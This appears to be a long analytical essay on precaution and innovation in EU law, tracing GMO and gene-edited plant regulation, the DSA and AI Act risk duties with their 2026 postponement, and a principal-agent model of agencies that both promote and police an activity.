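Companies could keep selling PFAS while the authorities spent years assessing them. With a genetically modified organism (GMO), delay keeps the product off the market, because nobody may plant or sell one in the EU until the authorities have approved it. A government that dislikes GMOs therefore has little reason to hurry.

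EU law defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, with genetic material altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. A well-known example is MON810, a maize that makes its own insecticide because scientists added a gene from a soil bacterium.

### From application to approval

Directive 2001/18 covers the release of GMOs into the environment, including field trials and cultivation, and Regulation 1829/2003 covers genetically modified food and feed. A company that wants approval for a genetically modified maize as both a crop and animal feed can apply for both under the regulation. The directive's objective clause refers to the precautionary principle, but neither law's objective clause mentions innovation or competitiveness.

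The company sends its application to the national authority of one member state. It includes studies comparing the plant with a conventional one, a method for detecting it and, for living plants and seeds, an environmental risk assessment and a monitoring plan. The authority passes the application to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which the EU founded after the mad cow crisis to separate food safety science from policy. EFSA aims to give its opinion within six months, but this period is paused whenever it asks for more data, and many applications take years.

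The Commission then drafts a decision. It normally follows EFSA, although the regulation lets it consider "other legitimate factors". Officials from the member states vote on the draft in a standing committee and then, if necessary, an appeal committee, as they do for pesticides. A vote without a qualified majority either way is called "no opinion", and after a second "no opinion" the Commission has to decide alone.

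An approval normally lasts ten years. Sellers must keep records that let the authorities trace the product, and must label food and feed made from GMOs. They may leave out the label if accidental or unavoidable traces make up no more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate genetically modified feed need no label. The Commission or a government can stop the use of an approved GMO in an emergency only if it has scientific evidence that the GMO is likely to pose a serious risk.

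### The moratorium and the WTO ruling

Under an earlier directive, governments approved some GMOs without much trouble. But in June 1999, five of them declared they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and traceability, and approvals stopped for about five years. The United States, Canada and Argentina, which export genetically modified crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003.

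In September 2006, the WTO panel in *EC–Biotech* found that the EU had applied a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, which had caused "undue delay" in its approval procedures, in breach of the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

The EU had argued that the science was still developing and that a cautious approach required time. The panel accepted that officials may need time to study new information, but held that neither uncertainty nor dissatisfaction with the existing rules allowed them to delay a decision indefinitely. A government with too little evidence can refuse an application, approve it with conditions or take a provisional measure. The panel also ruled against nine national bans, because scientists had been able to assess the products and their assessments did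 not support the bans.

It did not rule on whether GMOs are safe or whether the EU may require approval before sale. It also declined to decide whether precaution had become a general principle of international law. The EU could therefore keep a strict system as long as officials reached decisions.

### Votes without a majority

The 2001 and 2003 laws met the demand for stricter rules but did not produce agreement among member states. According to Times Higher Education's *Member States fail to agree on new GM authorisation* (2003), national officials voted in December 2003 on imports of Bt-11, an insect-resistant sweetcorn, in what some saw as the first test of the new regime. They did not reach a qualified majority, and the Commission itself approved the sweetcorn the following May.

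The European Commission reported in *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) that governments had still never reached a qualified majority for or against a GMO since the 2003 regulation took effect. Such deadlock is rare for most other subjects. In 2012, only 82 of 1,946 votes in all the EU's standing committees ended in "no opinion".

Support for growing GMOs in Europe, as opposed to importing them, fell steeply:

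| Vote | Crop | For | Against | Abstained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | MON810 maize | 10 | 1 | 4 | Approved |
| 2007 | Amflora potato | 10 | 11 | 6 | Commission approved it in 2010; a court annulled the approval in 2013 |
| 2009 | 1507 and Bt11 maize | 6 | 12 | 7 | No decision |
| 2014 | 1507 maize | 5 | 19 | 4 | No decision |

In 2014, 19 governments opposed the 1507 maize but could not block it, because their votes, weighted roughly by population, fell short of the threshold. Abstentions made this more likely, since they keep opponents from reaching the majority they need. Mühlböck and Tosun (2017) therefore describe abstaining, in *How EU member states have tried (and failed) to reach agreement*, as in effect a soft form of approval. A government that abstains can also deny responsibility for the result. Mühlböck and Tosun studied votes from 2004 to 2014 and found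 that Austria, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece and Luxembourg always voted against GMOs and Finland always voted for them. Many other governments changed sides, partly in response to public opinion and to which parties were in office.

The EU has approved far more GMOs for import than for cultivation. More governments usually vote for imports than against, and after a "no opinion" the Commission approves them. It had approved 58 GMOs for food and feed before it added ten more in April 2015. It reported only three approvals for cultivation since 1990, and only MON810 was still approved. In 2013 farmers planted MON810 on about 149,000 hectares, or 1.5 per cent of the EU's maize area, and more than nine-tenths of the MON810 crop was in Spain.

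Part of this difference makes sense as precaution, because a crop in a field can spread pollen or harm insects, while soya meal in a trough can't. There is also an economic reason, as governments have been strictest where strictness was least expensive. In 2013 the EU imported more than 60 per cent of the plant protein it needed, mostly as soya from countries where about 90 per cent of the crop was genetically modified. European farmers could easily do without modified maize seed, but livestock farmers could not easily replace the soya.

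The European Commission argues that it has little choice after a "no opinion". A law that bans a product until someone approves it must give the applicant an answer within a reasonable time. Politicians may reject scientific advice on scientific grounds, as in *Pfizer*, but most objections to GMOs are not scientific. The Commission has never managed to justify an EU-wide ban on other grounds for a product that EFSA considers safe.

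This account fits imports better than cultivation. In 2001 Pioneer applied to market 1507 maize for cultivation, and in 2013 the General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* reports that further votes after 2014 also ended in "no opinion". In 2024 MON810 was still the only genetically modified crop that EU farmers could plant.

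In 2017 the Commission proposed to ignore abstentions when counting votes in the appeal committee, but Parliament and the Council could not agree. According to the European Commission's *Report on the working of committees in 2023* (2024), the appeal committee reached "no opinion" on all 22 drafts it discussed that year, and the Commission adopted every one. Twenty-one concerned health and food, a category that includes GMOs and other products.

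### The national opt-outs

Lawmakers had more success working around the deadlock. Since 2015, Directive 2015/412 has let national governments restrict or ban the cultivation of a GMO that the EU has approved. They can do so on grounds such as farm policy, land use and economic effects, but not on the health and environmental risks that EFSA assesses. The EU still decides whether a crop is safe.

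By October 2015, 17 countries had opted out, as had Wallonia in Belgium and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom. Most of these opt-outs were easy because, during a transitional period, a government could ask the company, through the Commission, to leave its territory out of the approval, and the companies did not object. These governments never had to defend their reasons in court.

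The Commission wanted to extend the opt-outs to imported food and feed. Members of the European Parliament feared that this would endanger livestock production, which depends on the imports, and the Council had not taken a position by the end of 2024, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. A national ban on imports would also be harder to reconcile with the internal market than a ban on cultivation, because imported products such as soya meal are traded across borders.

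### Confédération paysanne

The 2001 directive exempts the products of mutagenesis from its approval system, which became important once gene editing arrived. Breeders have used mutagenesis since the middle of the twentieth century, exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and then selecting the useful plants. Newer tools such as CRISPR, described in 2012, can also cause mutations without adding foreign genes, but at a chosen place in the genome.

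The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other associations asked France's highest administrative court whether the exemption covered the newer methods. Their main concern was herbicide-tolerant crops. The French court referred the question to the Court of Justice, which answered on 25 July 2018 in case C-528/16.

The judges first held that a plant with an induced mutation is a GMO, because someone has altered its genes in a way that does not occur naturally. They read the exemption in light of Recital 17 of the directive, which refers to techniques that breeders have conventionally used in a number of applications and that have a long safety record. The exemption therefore covers mutation by radiation or chemicals, but not methods that appeared, or that scientists mostly developed, after 2001.

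The judges reasoned that direct changes to a plant's genes can have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and that the new methods let breeders produce modified varieties much faster and in much larger numbers. The risks might therefore resemble those of earlier GMOs. The judges concluded that exempting the new methods would undermine the directive's aim of avoiding harm and fail to respect the precautionary principle. Advocate General Michal Bobek, who advised the Court, had proposed a wider exemption.

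The Court needed less evidence of harm than the Council had needed in *Pfizer*. The Council was banning a product already on the market, whereas lawmakers had already required approval for GMOs by default, so the judges only had to decide which products were exempt. They used a non-binding recital to help interpret the exemption because it was unclear.

As a result, a breeder who obtained a mutation with radiation could sell the plant as conventional, while one who made the identical change with CRISPR needed full GMO approval, even though no laboratory could tell the two plants apart.

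### Two categories from 2028

In 2019 the Council asked the Commission to study the consequences of the judgment. The Commission concluded in 2021 that the GMO rules did not suit some of the newer methods and proposed a separate law in 2023. That proposal became the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), Regulation 2026/1388, which entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old rules govern these plants, according to the European Commission.

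The law covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which creates mutations at chosen places in the genome, or by cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from the same species or one that can crossbreed with it. It calls them NGT plants, after "new genomic techniques". Plants with genes from unrelated species, such as MON810 maize, remain under the old rules.

Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. Officials apply the fixed criteria in Annex I instead of judging this case by case. With targeted mutagenesis, breeders may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) at a time and delete any number. They may make at most three such changes in each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein. With cisgenesis, they may insert longer sequences from the breeders' gene pool, generally if the insertion does not interrupt one of the plant's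 own genes.

The total must not exceed 20 changes per basic set of chromosomes. The limit is therefore 40 changes for a plant with two sets, such as maize, 80 for a potato with four sets, and 120 for bread wheat with six sets.

A company can ask for category 1 status before a field trial. One national authority then checks the file within 30 working days, after which the Commission and the other governments have 20 days to object, but only on whether the plant meets the conditions. If nobody objects, the national authority's decision also allows sale throughout the EU. A company without the status applies to EFSA before selling the plant. EFSA has 30 working days to give a statement, and the Commission has another 30 to decide. Either route should take about three months.

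Governments can't create a deadlock at this stage. When the decision is made at EU level, the committee of national officials only advises, so the Commission can go ahead without a qualified majority. Lawmakers justified this in Recital 58 by saying the check is technical and "does not involve any risk assessment or risk management considerations".

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Officials check the criteria | EFSA assesses the risk, governments vote and the Commission decides |
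| Label | On seed and other breeding material only | On food and feed as well |
| National cultivation bans | No GMO opt-out | Opt-out available |
| Organic farming | Prohibited, but unavoidable traces allowed | Prohibited |

The rules are also lighter for category 2 plants. EFSA can ask for less data where the changes are simple, and officials can waive environmental monitoring if the company justifies it. After the first renewal, an approval normally has no expiry date. If a plant has a trait that may help sustainability, such as drought tolerance, the applicant is entitled to an opinion within four months instead of six.

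A plant can meet every genetic criterion and still belong in category 2, because Annex II excludes from category 1 any plant intended to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticidal substance. Weeds can become resistant if farmers rely on one herbicide, and insecticidal plants may harm bees. Recital 19 acknowledges that herbicide-tolerant crops can cause these problems whatever the breeding method. The law is therefore stricter with an edited plant than with a conventionally bred one that has the same trait. This makes sense if the aim is to limit herbicide use, but it departs from the idea of equivalence.

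### What Article 1 and Recital 11 each promise

Article 1, the binding objective clause, aims at a high level of protection "in accordance with the precautionary principle" and at a working internal market, "while enhancing innovation, sustainability and competitiveness". The wording is close to that of REACH and, like REACH, does not rank the aims. Unlike the 2001 directive, it includes economic aims, which are new to GMO law.

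Recital 11 refers to "a precautionary and science-based approach" instead of the precautionary principle, and that phrase has no settled definition in EU law. Its economic aim is also broader, because the rules should enable companies to develop and sell these plants and strengthen European agriculture and food businesses "at Union and world level". A court could use the recital to interpret Article 1 but not to remove the precautionary principle from it.

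Lawmakers were cautious about what they let into the lighter system. They left out animals, fungi and microorganisms because scientists know less about them, and excluded certain rearranged genes because EFSA had linked them to new hazards. Officials still weigh uncertain risks for category 2 plants, but they only check category 1 plants against a list. Lawmakers therefore exercised precaution for category 1 when they wrote the list, and nobody exercises it again for each plant.

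The Commission can amend the criteria only to keep up with scientific knowledge about what nature and conventional breeding can produce, not to promote competitiveness. It must publish a report showing that the plants would still pose a similar potential risk.

### The case for the reform

The strongest argument for the new law is consistency. If two plants have identical DNA, it is hard to explain why only one should need years of assessment. According to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*, these techniques are also faster and cheaper than conventional breeding and can produce crops that resist drought, pests and disease. Lower approval costs should especially help small breeders, who can least afford a GMO application.

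Supporters can also cite EFSA, which concluded in July 2024 that plants meeting the Commission's proposed criteria for category 1 could count as equivalent to conventional plants and posed no additional risks. Thirty European farming and food organisations welcomed the law, according to *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026), published by ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology.

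Some scientists think the reform does not go far enough. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) write that its remaining limits include the exclusion of some traits from category 1 and the lack of a route for edited farm animals and microorganisms.

### Objections on equivalence, labels and patents

Critics doubt that passing the genetic test shows a plant is safe. Greenpeace's *EU food safety watchdog backs controversial Commission plan on new GMO plants* (2024) cites ANSES, the French food safety agency, among national bodies that warned of potential risks and wanted safety checks on all such plants. The Annex I test is based on the number and length of genetic changes, not their effects, and one small change can matter more than a long deletion. The best answer is that conventional breeding also produces changes of unknown effect,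 without any GMO assessment. If a category 1 food differs significantly in nutrition or undesirable substances, companies must also submit it to the separate safety assessment for novel foods.

That answer deals with a single plant, so it does not fully meet the concern that the Court of Justice raised in 2018 about the speed and number of new varieties. Lawmakers rely on monitoring to address that concern. The Commission must report between three and seven years after the first decision on an NGT plant and carry out an evaluation two or three years after the report, so the evaluation could come a decade after the first plants. It may also reveal little about health, because shoppers will not know which food contains category 1 plants and laboratories often can't tell either.

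The labelling objection is mainly about choice. ARGE Gentechnik-frei (2026), which represents Austrian producers of food without genetic engineering, complains that the law removes labelling and traceability for most NGT products and creates large obstacles for its members. Supporters reply that inspectors could not verify a food label by testing. Inspectors could still check documents, as they do for organic food, and seed bags will carry the mark "NGT-1". Food labels would therefore be possible if food companies kept the supporting records, but lawmakers decided that this was not worth the cost for plants they regard as conventional.

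Both sides of the patent debate appeal to innovation. A company can have its plant treated as conventional and still hold a patent on it. Patents reward the company that develops a trait, but they can make it expensive or risky for other breeders to use that trait in new varieties. Parliament voted in 2024 to ban patents on NGT plants. It later dropped the ban, and amendments to restore most of it fell short of an absolute majority in 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's note *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026).

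The final law requires companies to disclose the patents they know of. A patent holder that seeks category 1 status must state whether it will license them on fair terms, but it may answer no, and officials do not verify the answers. One year after the first products reach the market, the Commission will begin studying how patents affect breeders and farmers, and it will propose legislation where appropriate if it finds serious barriers. The law will therefore apply to small breeders before its effects on them have been studied, and any remedy would require a new law.

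Opponents have now gone to court. Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026) reported that the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, announced a lawsuit in September 2026, citing health fears and calling the law a matter of business. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an organic farming association, welcomed the announcement and argued that the law breaches the precautionary principle. The campaign site GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* lists the Slovak case as C-1034/26 and a second one, by the organic breeders Dottenfelder Bio-Saat and others, as T-622/26. The breeders may never get a ruling on the substance because private parties, unlike member states, can challenge a law of this kind only if it concerns them directly and individually.

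Slovakia will probably have to show that lawmakers made a manifest error. In *Blaise* the Court of Justice upheld the pesticide rules largely because they require companies to prove that a product is safe. A company seeking category 1 status must prove only that its plant is equivalent to a conventional one. The defence therefore depends on whether equivalence is an adequate substitute for proof of safety, and EFSA's 2024 opinion is the best evidence that it is.

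## Digital law: risk tiers, sandboxes and postponed duties

Like the category 1 test for edited plants, EU digital law relies on lists that lawmakers wrote in advance, but it leaves most of the checking to companies. A firm rarely needs approval to launch a social network or a hiring algorithm, but before the launch it must look for possible harm, reduce it and record what it found. These duties are precautionary because they apply before anyone has proved harm, although the laws that impose them seldom use the word.

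### Looking for harm before launch

Since May 2018, Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to carry out an impact assessment before they use personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. A bank that wants software to decide who gets a loan, for example, must describe what the software does, explain why it needs the data, assess the risks to applicants and set out safeguards. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the bank must consult the data protection authority, which normally has eight weeks to advise and can forbid the project.

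The authority may never see the assessment, because the bank itself decides whether the risk is high and whether its safeguards are good enough. The GDPR resembles REACH registration in this respect.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, goes further for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess how their services may affect such things as elections, public health and children, act on the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on those risks, and send the Commission a report.

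### TikTok Lite

TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a new version of its app, in France and Spain in April 2024. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. The European Commission feared that the programme could be addictive, especially for minors, and that TikTok had not properly assessed this risk beforehand (*TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024).

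On 17 April the Commission asked TikTok for information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted commitments from TikTok concerning investigation into TikTok Lite Rewards*. Five days later, having received no risk assessment report from TikTok, it opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the TikTok Lite Rewards programme. TikTok suspended the programme voluntarily on 24 April. In August it promised to withdraw the programme permanently from the EU and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal. The Commission made these promises binding, so TikTok could be fined for breaking them, and closed the case after 105 days, the first it had closed under the DSA.

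The company's failure to produce an assessment was enough for the Commission to start proceedings, and was much easier to establish than that the rewards were addictive, which the Commission did not have to prove. In *Pfizer*, the Council needed scientific data that supported the risk.

The case is weak evidence of how the duty would work in a harder dispute, though. No court tested the Commission's reasoning, and TikTok gave up a programme that was only weeks old in two countries. A platform that had built its business around a feature would have had more reason to fight. Platforms also judge first whether a feature is critical, so the duty depends on the Commission noticing when they get it wrong.

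### Article 1 of the AI Act

The objective clause of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) begins with making the market work better and encouraging the use of trustworthy AI that puts people first, "while ensuring a high level of protection" for health, safety, fundamental rights and other values, "and supporting innovation". It gives neither protection nor innovation priority over the other. REACH puts protection first, but its authorisation rules show that the order of a law's aims is a poor guide to how strict it is.

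The Act names neither the precautionary principle nor the innovation principle. Recital 26 refers instead to a risk-based approach. Anyone arguing from precaution in court would have to rely on it as a general principle of EU law, as the judges described it in *Artegodan*. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that the recitals of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models do refer to precaution by name, together with proportionality.

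### Bans, duties and relief

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for, with separate rules for general-purpose models. Since February 2025 it has banned some uses, including social scoring and, except for medical or safety purposes, software that infers employees' emotions at work. These bans are protective, but they are precautionary only in a loose sense, since lawmakers banned social scoring because they thought it was wrong, not because its effects were scientifically uncertain.

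High-risk systems are either AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, or uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, credit and the courts. The maker of software that ranks job applicants, for instance, will have to assess and reduce its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and design the software so that a person can oversee it. For Annex III uses other than biometrics, the maker then certifies its own compliance. These duties are mainly meant to protect people, although a single set of rules also spares companies from meeting 27 national ones.

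For some other systems, companies only have to be open about the use of AI, for example by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. For most AI systems, such as spam filters, the Act imposes no duties on companies beyond a general one on staff training.

Regulatory sandboxes support innovation. Each member state must have at least one. A company agrees on a test plan with the authorities before it starts, and they can suspend or stop the test if serious risks appear. A company that follows the plan in good faith is not fined under the Act, though it remains liable for any damage. Spain opened the first national sandbox for high-risk systems.

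*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) lists the advantages of sandboxes for companies, including clearer legal advice and documents that speed up later checks. These mostly help companies meet known rules, and a sandbox devoted to paperwork is unlikely to reveal harms that research would miss.

The law also supports innovation by letting smaller firms submit simpler technical documentation and by lowering their maximum fines. Lawmakers have since extended parts of this relief to firms with up to about 750 staff, though not the lower fines for banned practices. The reasoning is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. But the harm a system can do depends on how many people it affects, and a start-up with ten employees can sell hiring software to hundreds of employers. The law therefore simplifies the paperwork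 but keeps the required level of protection the same, which is sensible if the paperwork was excessive.

### Precaution or proportionality

Legal scholars disagree about which principle explains the tiers. Some interpret the bans as precaution, though not labelled as such, and the lower tiers as proportionality, because the duties become lighter as the risk falls.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) emphasises proportionality throughout. In this account, lawmakers first weigh a system's possible harm against its purpose, which explains why employers generally may not use emotion recognition but may use it for safety. Lawmakers then choose whether to avoid the risk with a ban, reduce it with duties or accept it because the burdens of regulation would outweigh its benefits. The paper associates precaution with older EU laws on the environment,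 health and safety.

They also point out that the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but that neither lawmakers nor the Commission has provided a method for calculating it. They think the Act implies that severity should come first. Putting severity first brings back some precaution, because a severe harm can then count even when nobody can estimate its probability well.

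If companies choose the method themselves, Gasiola and colleagues expect some "risk hacking". Under Article 6(3), a provider may treat a system in a listed area as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk. A company could describe a program that analyses evidence for judges as a filing aid. It would have to document this assessment and register the system, but would avoid the main duties.

Other critics think the Act is stricter than its risk-based label suggests. *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 working paper, supports risk-based regulation but argues that important provisions of the Act are not risk-based. The American think tank AEI (2024) objects that current AI rules use risk-management methods derived from the precautionary principle, and that these methods suited earlier data-analysis systems but not large language models. It prefers rules for specific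 applications.

A related dispute concerned how far companies must reduce risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required makers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argued that this was unworkable, conflicted with proportionality and might tempt companies to stop at an arbitrary point without justifying it. The final version requires makers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible" and to keep the remaining risk acceptable. This standard is close to the old German rule that a factory must use the filters that the state of the art allows, and it gives little guidance on cost.

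The tiers fit proportionality better than precaution in how they treat unforeseen uses. A new GMO is illegal until the authorities approve it, whereas a new use of AI outside the lists is legal and carries no high-risk duties. The Commission can add such a use to Annex III only if it falls in one of the eight listed areas and poses at least as much risk as a use already on the list. The burden of proof therefore lies with the authority for the uses people have least experience with, which is the opposite of what a strong precautionary principle requires.

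Eguiluz and colleagues, two of whom work for the classified advertising group Adevinta, reject the idea that regulation and innovation conflict. They cite aviation, where the chance of a fatal accident per departure fell from about 1 in 25,000 in 1959 to 1 in 29 million as safety rules became stricter. Better engines and navigation also contributed, so the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from regulation. They also define innovation as responsible innovation, which removes much of the conflict by definition, but an official deciding whether to delay a useful medical program still faces it.

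### What changed in 2026

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November 2025, proposed to amend the Act before most of it applied. An omnibus is a law that changes several others at once. The member states' ambassadors confirmed a compromise on 13 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The adopted law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

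| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
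| Ban on AI systems for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The postponement can exempt some systems indefinitely. The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin only if their makers later change the design significantly. When lawmakers moved the start date, they moved this cut-off too. A recruitment program that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as its design remains much the same. Many systems will lose the exemption because software makers revise their products often, but the exemption also gives makers a reason not to improve old systems. If a public authority uses the system, the provider and the authority must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed. REACH was meant to end a similar exemption for old chemicals.

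The regulation also eased some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they must take measures to support that understanding. A component that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Machinery moved out of the main part of the Act, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

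In other respects the law became stricter. It now bans placing on the market AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to general image tools if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. It is also illegal to use any AI system for these purposes. Lawmakers added the ban because the abuse was already widespread, so it is ordinary prevention of a known harm.

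The AI Office, part of the Commission, is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms. It can now demand information, inspect business premises, impose fines and, as the Commission did with TikTok, make a company's promises binding. Supervision of AI inside a platform starts with the platform's risk assessment under the DSA.

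The AI Office may also run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises. These include chatbots, which people can use for almost anything, so the Office will find it harder to decide what to test for than a national authority testing a medical device.

### Why the duties moved

The Commission's main reason for the postponement was that the technical standards were late. An AI system that conforms to a harmonised European standard counts as complying with the corresponding part of the Act. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself how accurate or robust its system must be, and the authorities may later disagree.

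The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. One standard, on quality management, appeared that month, and the rest were still under development.

Member states were also slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. According to Recital 40 of the amending regulation, keeping the original date would have caused an unjustified increase in costs. The recitals also mention competitiveness and innovation, but the regulation mentions neither the innovation principle nor the precautionary principle. The legislators insist that they have not lowered the level of protection.

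The argument about standards supports some delay, because a vague duty with heavy fines may lead careful companies to withdraw useful products and do little to stop careless ones. But the case for waiting is strongest when regulators learn something about the danger in the meantime, and during this delay people will mostly learn how to comply. The postponed duties would have produced evidence, since they require makers to keep risk files and design systems that record events. Until those duties apply, the GDPR and discrimination law still protect people who apply for jobs or loans, but those laws do not require the same testing.

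The Commission originally wanted the duties to start once it had confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Parliament and the Council fixed the dates instead. This was better from a precautionary point of view, because company experts sit on the committees that write the standards, and an open date would have given them less reason to hurry. But if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same pressure in 2027.

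### Objections from both sides

European banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), although they still had to tell customers about chatbots from August 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only bought itself more time. Companies will indeed face nearly all the same high-risk duties when the delay ends, but the exemption for older systems makes the change more than cosmetic for those that sell early.

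Campaigners object that the Commission is using simplification to weaken protection without proper scrutiny. Their best evidence is *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*, which the European Ombudsman published in November 2025. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho examined proposals on corporate sustainability, farm policy and migrant smuggling. She found that the Commission had not fully justified their urgency to the public or documented why it departed from its own Better Regulation rules. Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability package. The Commission published the evidence for the farm proposal only after lawmakers had approved the proposal.

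In *Comments on the Commission's Reply to Ombudsman's complaint on Omnibus I Maladministration*, ClientEarth, one of the complainants, emphasised the lack of an impact assessment and a public consultation. Clean Clothes Campaign called on the Commission to stop using such methods in the other omnibus packages in *EU watchdog slams Commission’s undemocratic environmental rollbacks*. The Ombudswoman closed the sustainability case on 23 June 2026 without further inquiries, according to the case record in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman analysing Commission reply in inquiry related to omnibus package* (2025).

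None of her three inquiries concerned the AI proposal, so they do not prove that the Commission prepared it badly. The proposal also received more outside comment than critics sometimes imply. The EU's data protection bodies gave a joint opinion in January 2026, and Parliament and the Council had about seven months to examine the proposal.

The campaigners have a point about the missing comparison. The Commission published a staff working document with the AI proposal instead of carrying out a full impact assessment, which would have compared the cost of the duties with the harm they prevent. The Commission could describe the cost of starting the high-risk duties on time in some detail, since companies had complained about it. It did not publish a comparable estimate of the harm that 16 more months without those duties would do to the people the systems assess.

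## What happens inside an agency with two duties

When the Commission postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, the costs to companies were easier to describe than the harm to the public. An agency with a dual mandate to promote and police an activity has this problem all the time. Its staff can count the applications they processed and the companies they helped, but not the accidents they prevented. Economists have worked out how such an imbalance affects people with more than one task, and a few researchers have tested whether government agencies behave as the theory predicts.

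### How one task crowds out another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about teachers' pay. Teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores will probably work harder at teaching the basic skills in the test, but they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the test leaves out. Rewards therefore affect what people work on as well as how hard they work.

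A simplified version of the model shows what this means for a regulator. Suppose an agency divides its effort between approving products quickly (e₁) and detecting hazards (e₂). Politicians reward each unit of effort on speed by b₁ and each unit on detection by b₂. For a public body, the rewards are mostly larger budgets, praise and fewer hostile hearings. Effort also has a cost:

½(e₁² + e₂²) + γe₁e₂

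The first part means that each extra unit of effort on a task costs more than the last. The second part depends on γ (gamma), which measures how much the tasks interfere with each other. For example, γ is positive if the same few toxicologists have to do both.

The agency does best when the reward for a little more effort on each task equals its cost, so b₁ = e₁ + γe₂ and b₂ = e₂ + γe₁. Solving these equations gives:

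e₁ = (b₁ − γb₂) ÷ (1 − γ²)

The formula for e₂ is the same with b₁ and b₂ swapped. If γ is 0.5 and both rewards are 1, the agency puts 0.67 into each task. If ministers grow impatient with slow approvals and raise the reward for speed to 1.5, effort on speed doubles to 1.33 and effort on detection halves to 0.33. If they raise it to 2, detection falls to zero, even though the reward for finding hazards hasn't changed and nobody has told the staff to ignore them.

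The result is different if work on one task makes the other easier (γ is negative) or if lawmakers give each task to its own agency. In this table, the reward for detection is always 1, and each cell lists effort on speed, then effort on detection.

| Reward for speed | One agency, competing tasks (γ = 0.5) | One agency, tasks that help each other (γ = −0.5) | Two agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
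| 1.5 | 1.33 and 0.33 | 2.67 and 2.33 | 1.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 0 | 3.33 and 2.67 | 2 and 1 |

Splitting the duties between two agencies protects detection from the pressure for speed, although the comparison slightly overstates the advantage because it leaves out the need for two sets of staff. But if γ is negative, a single agency does more of both tasks, and a higher reward for speed also improves detection. Much of the argument about dual mandates is a disagreement about the sign of γ, which lawmakers rarely know when they design an agency.

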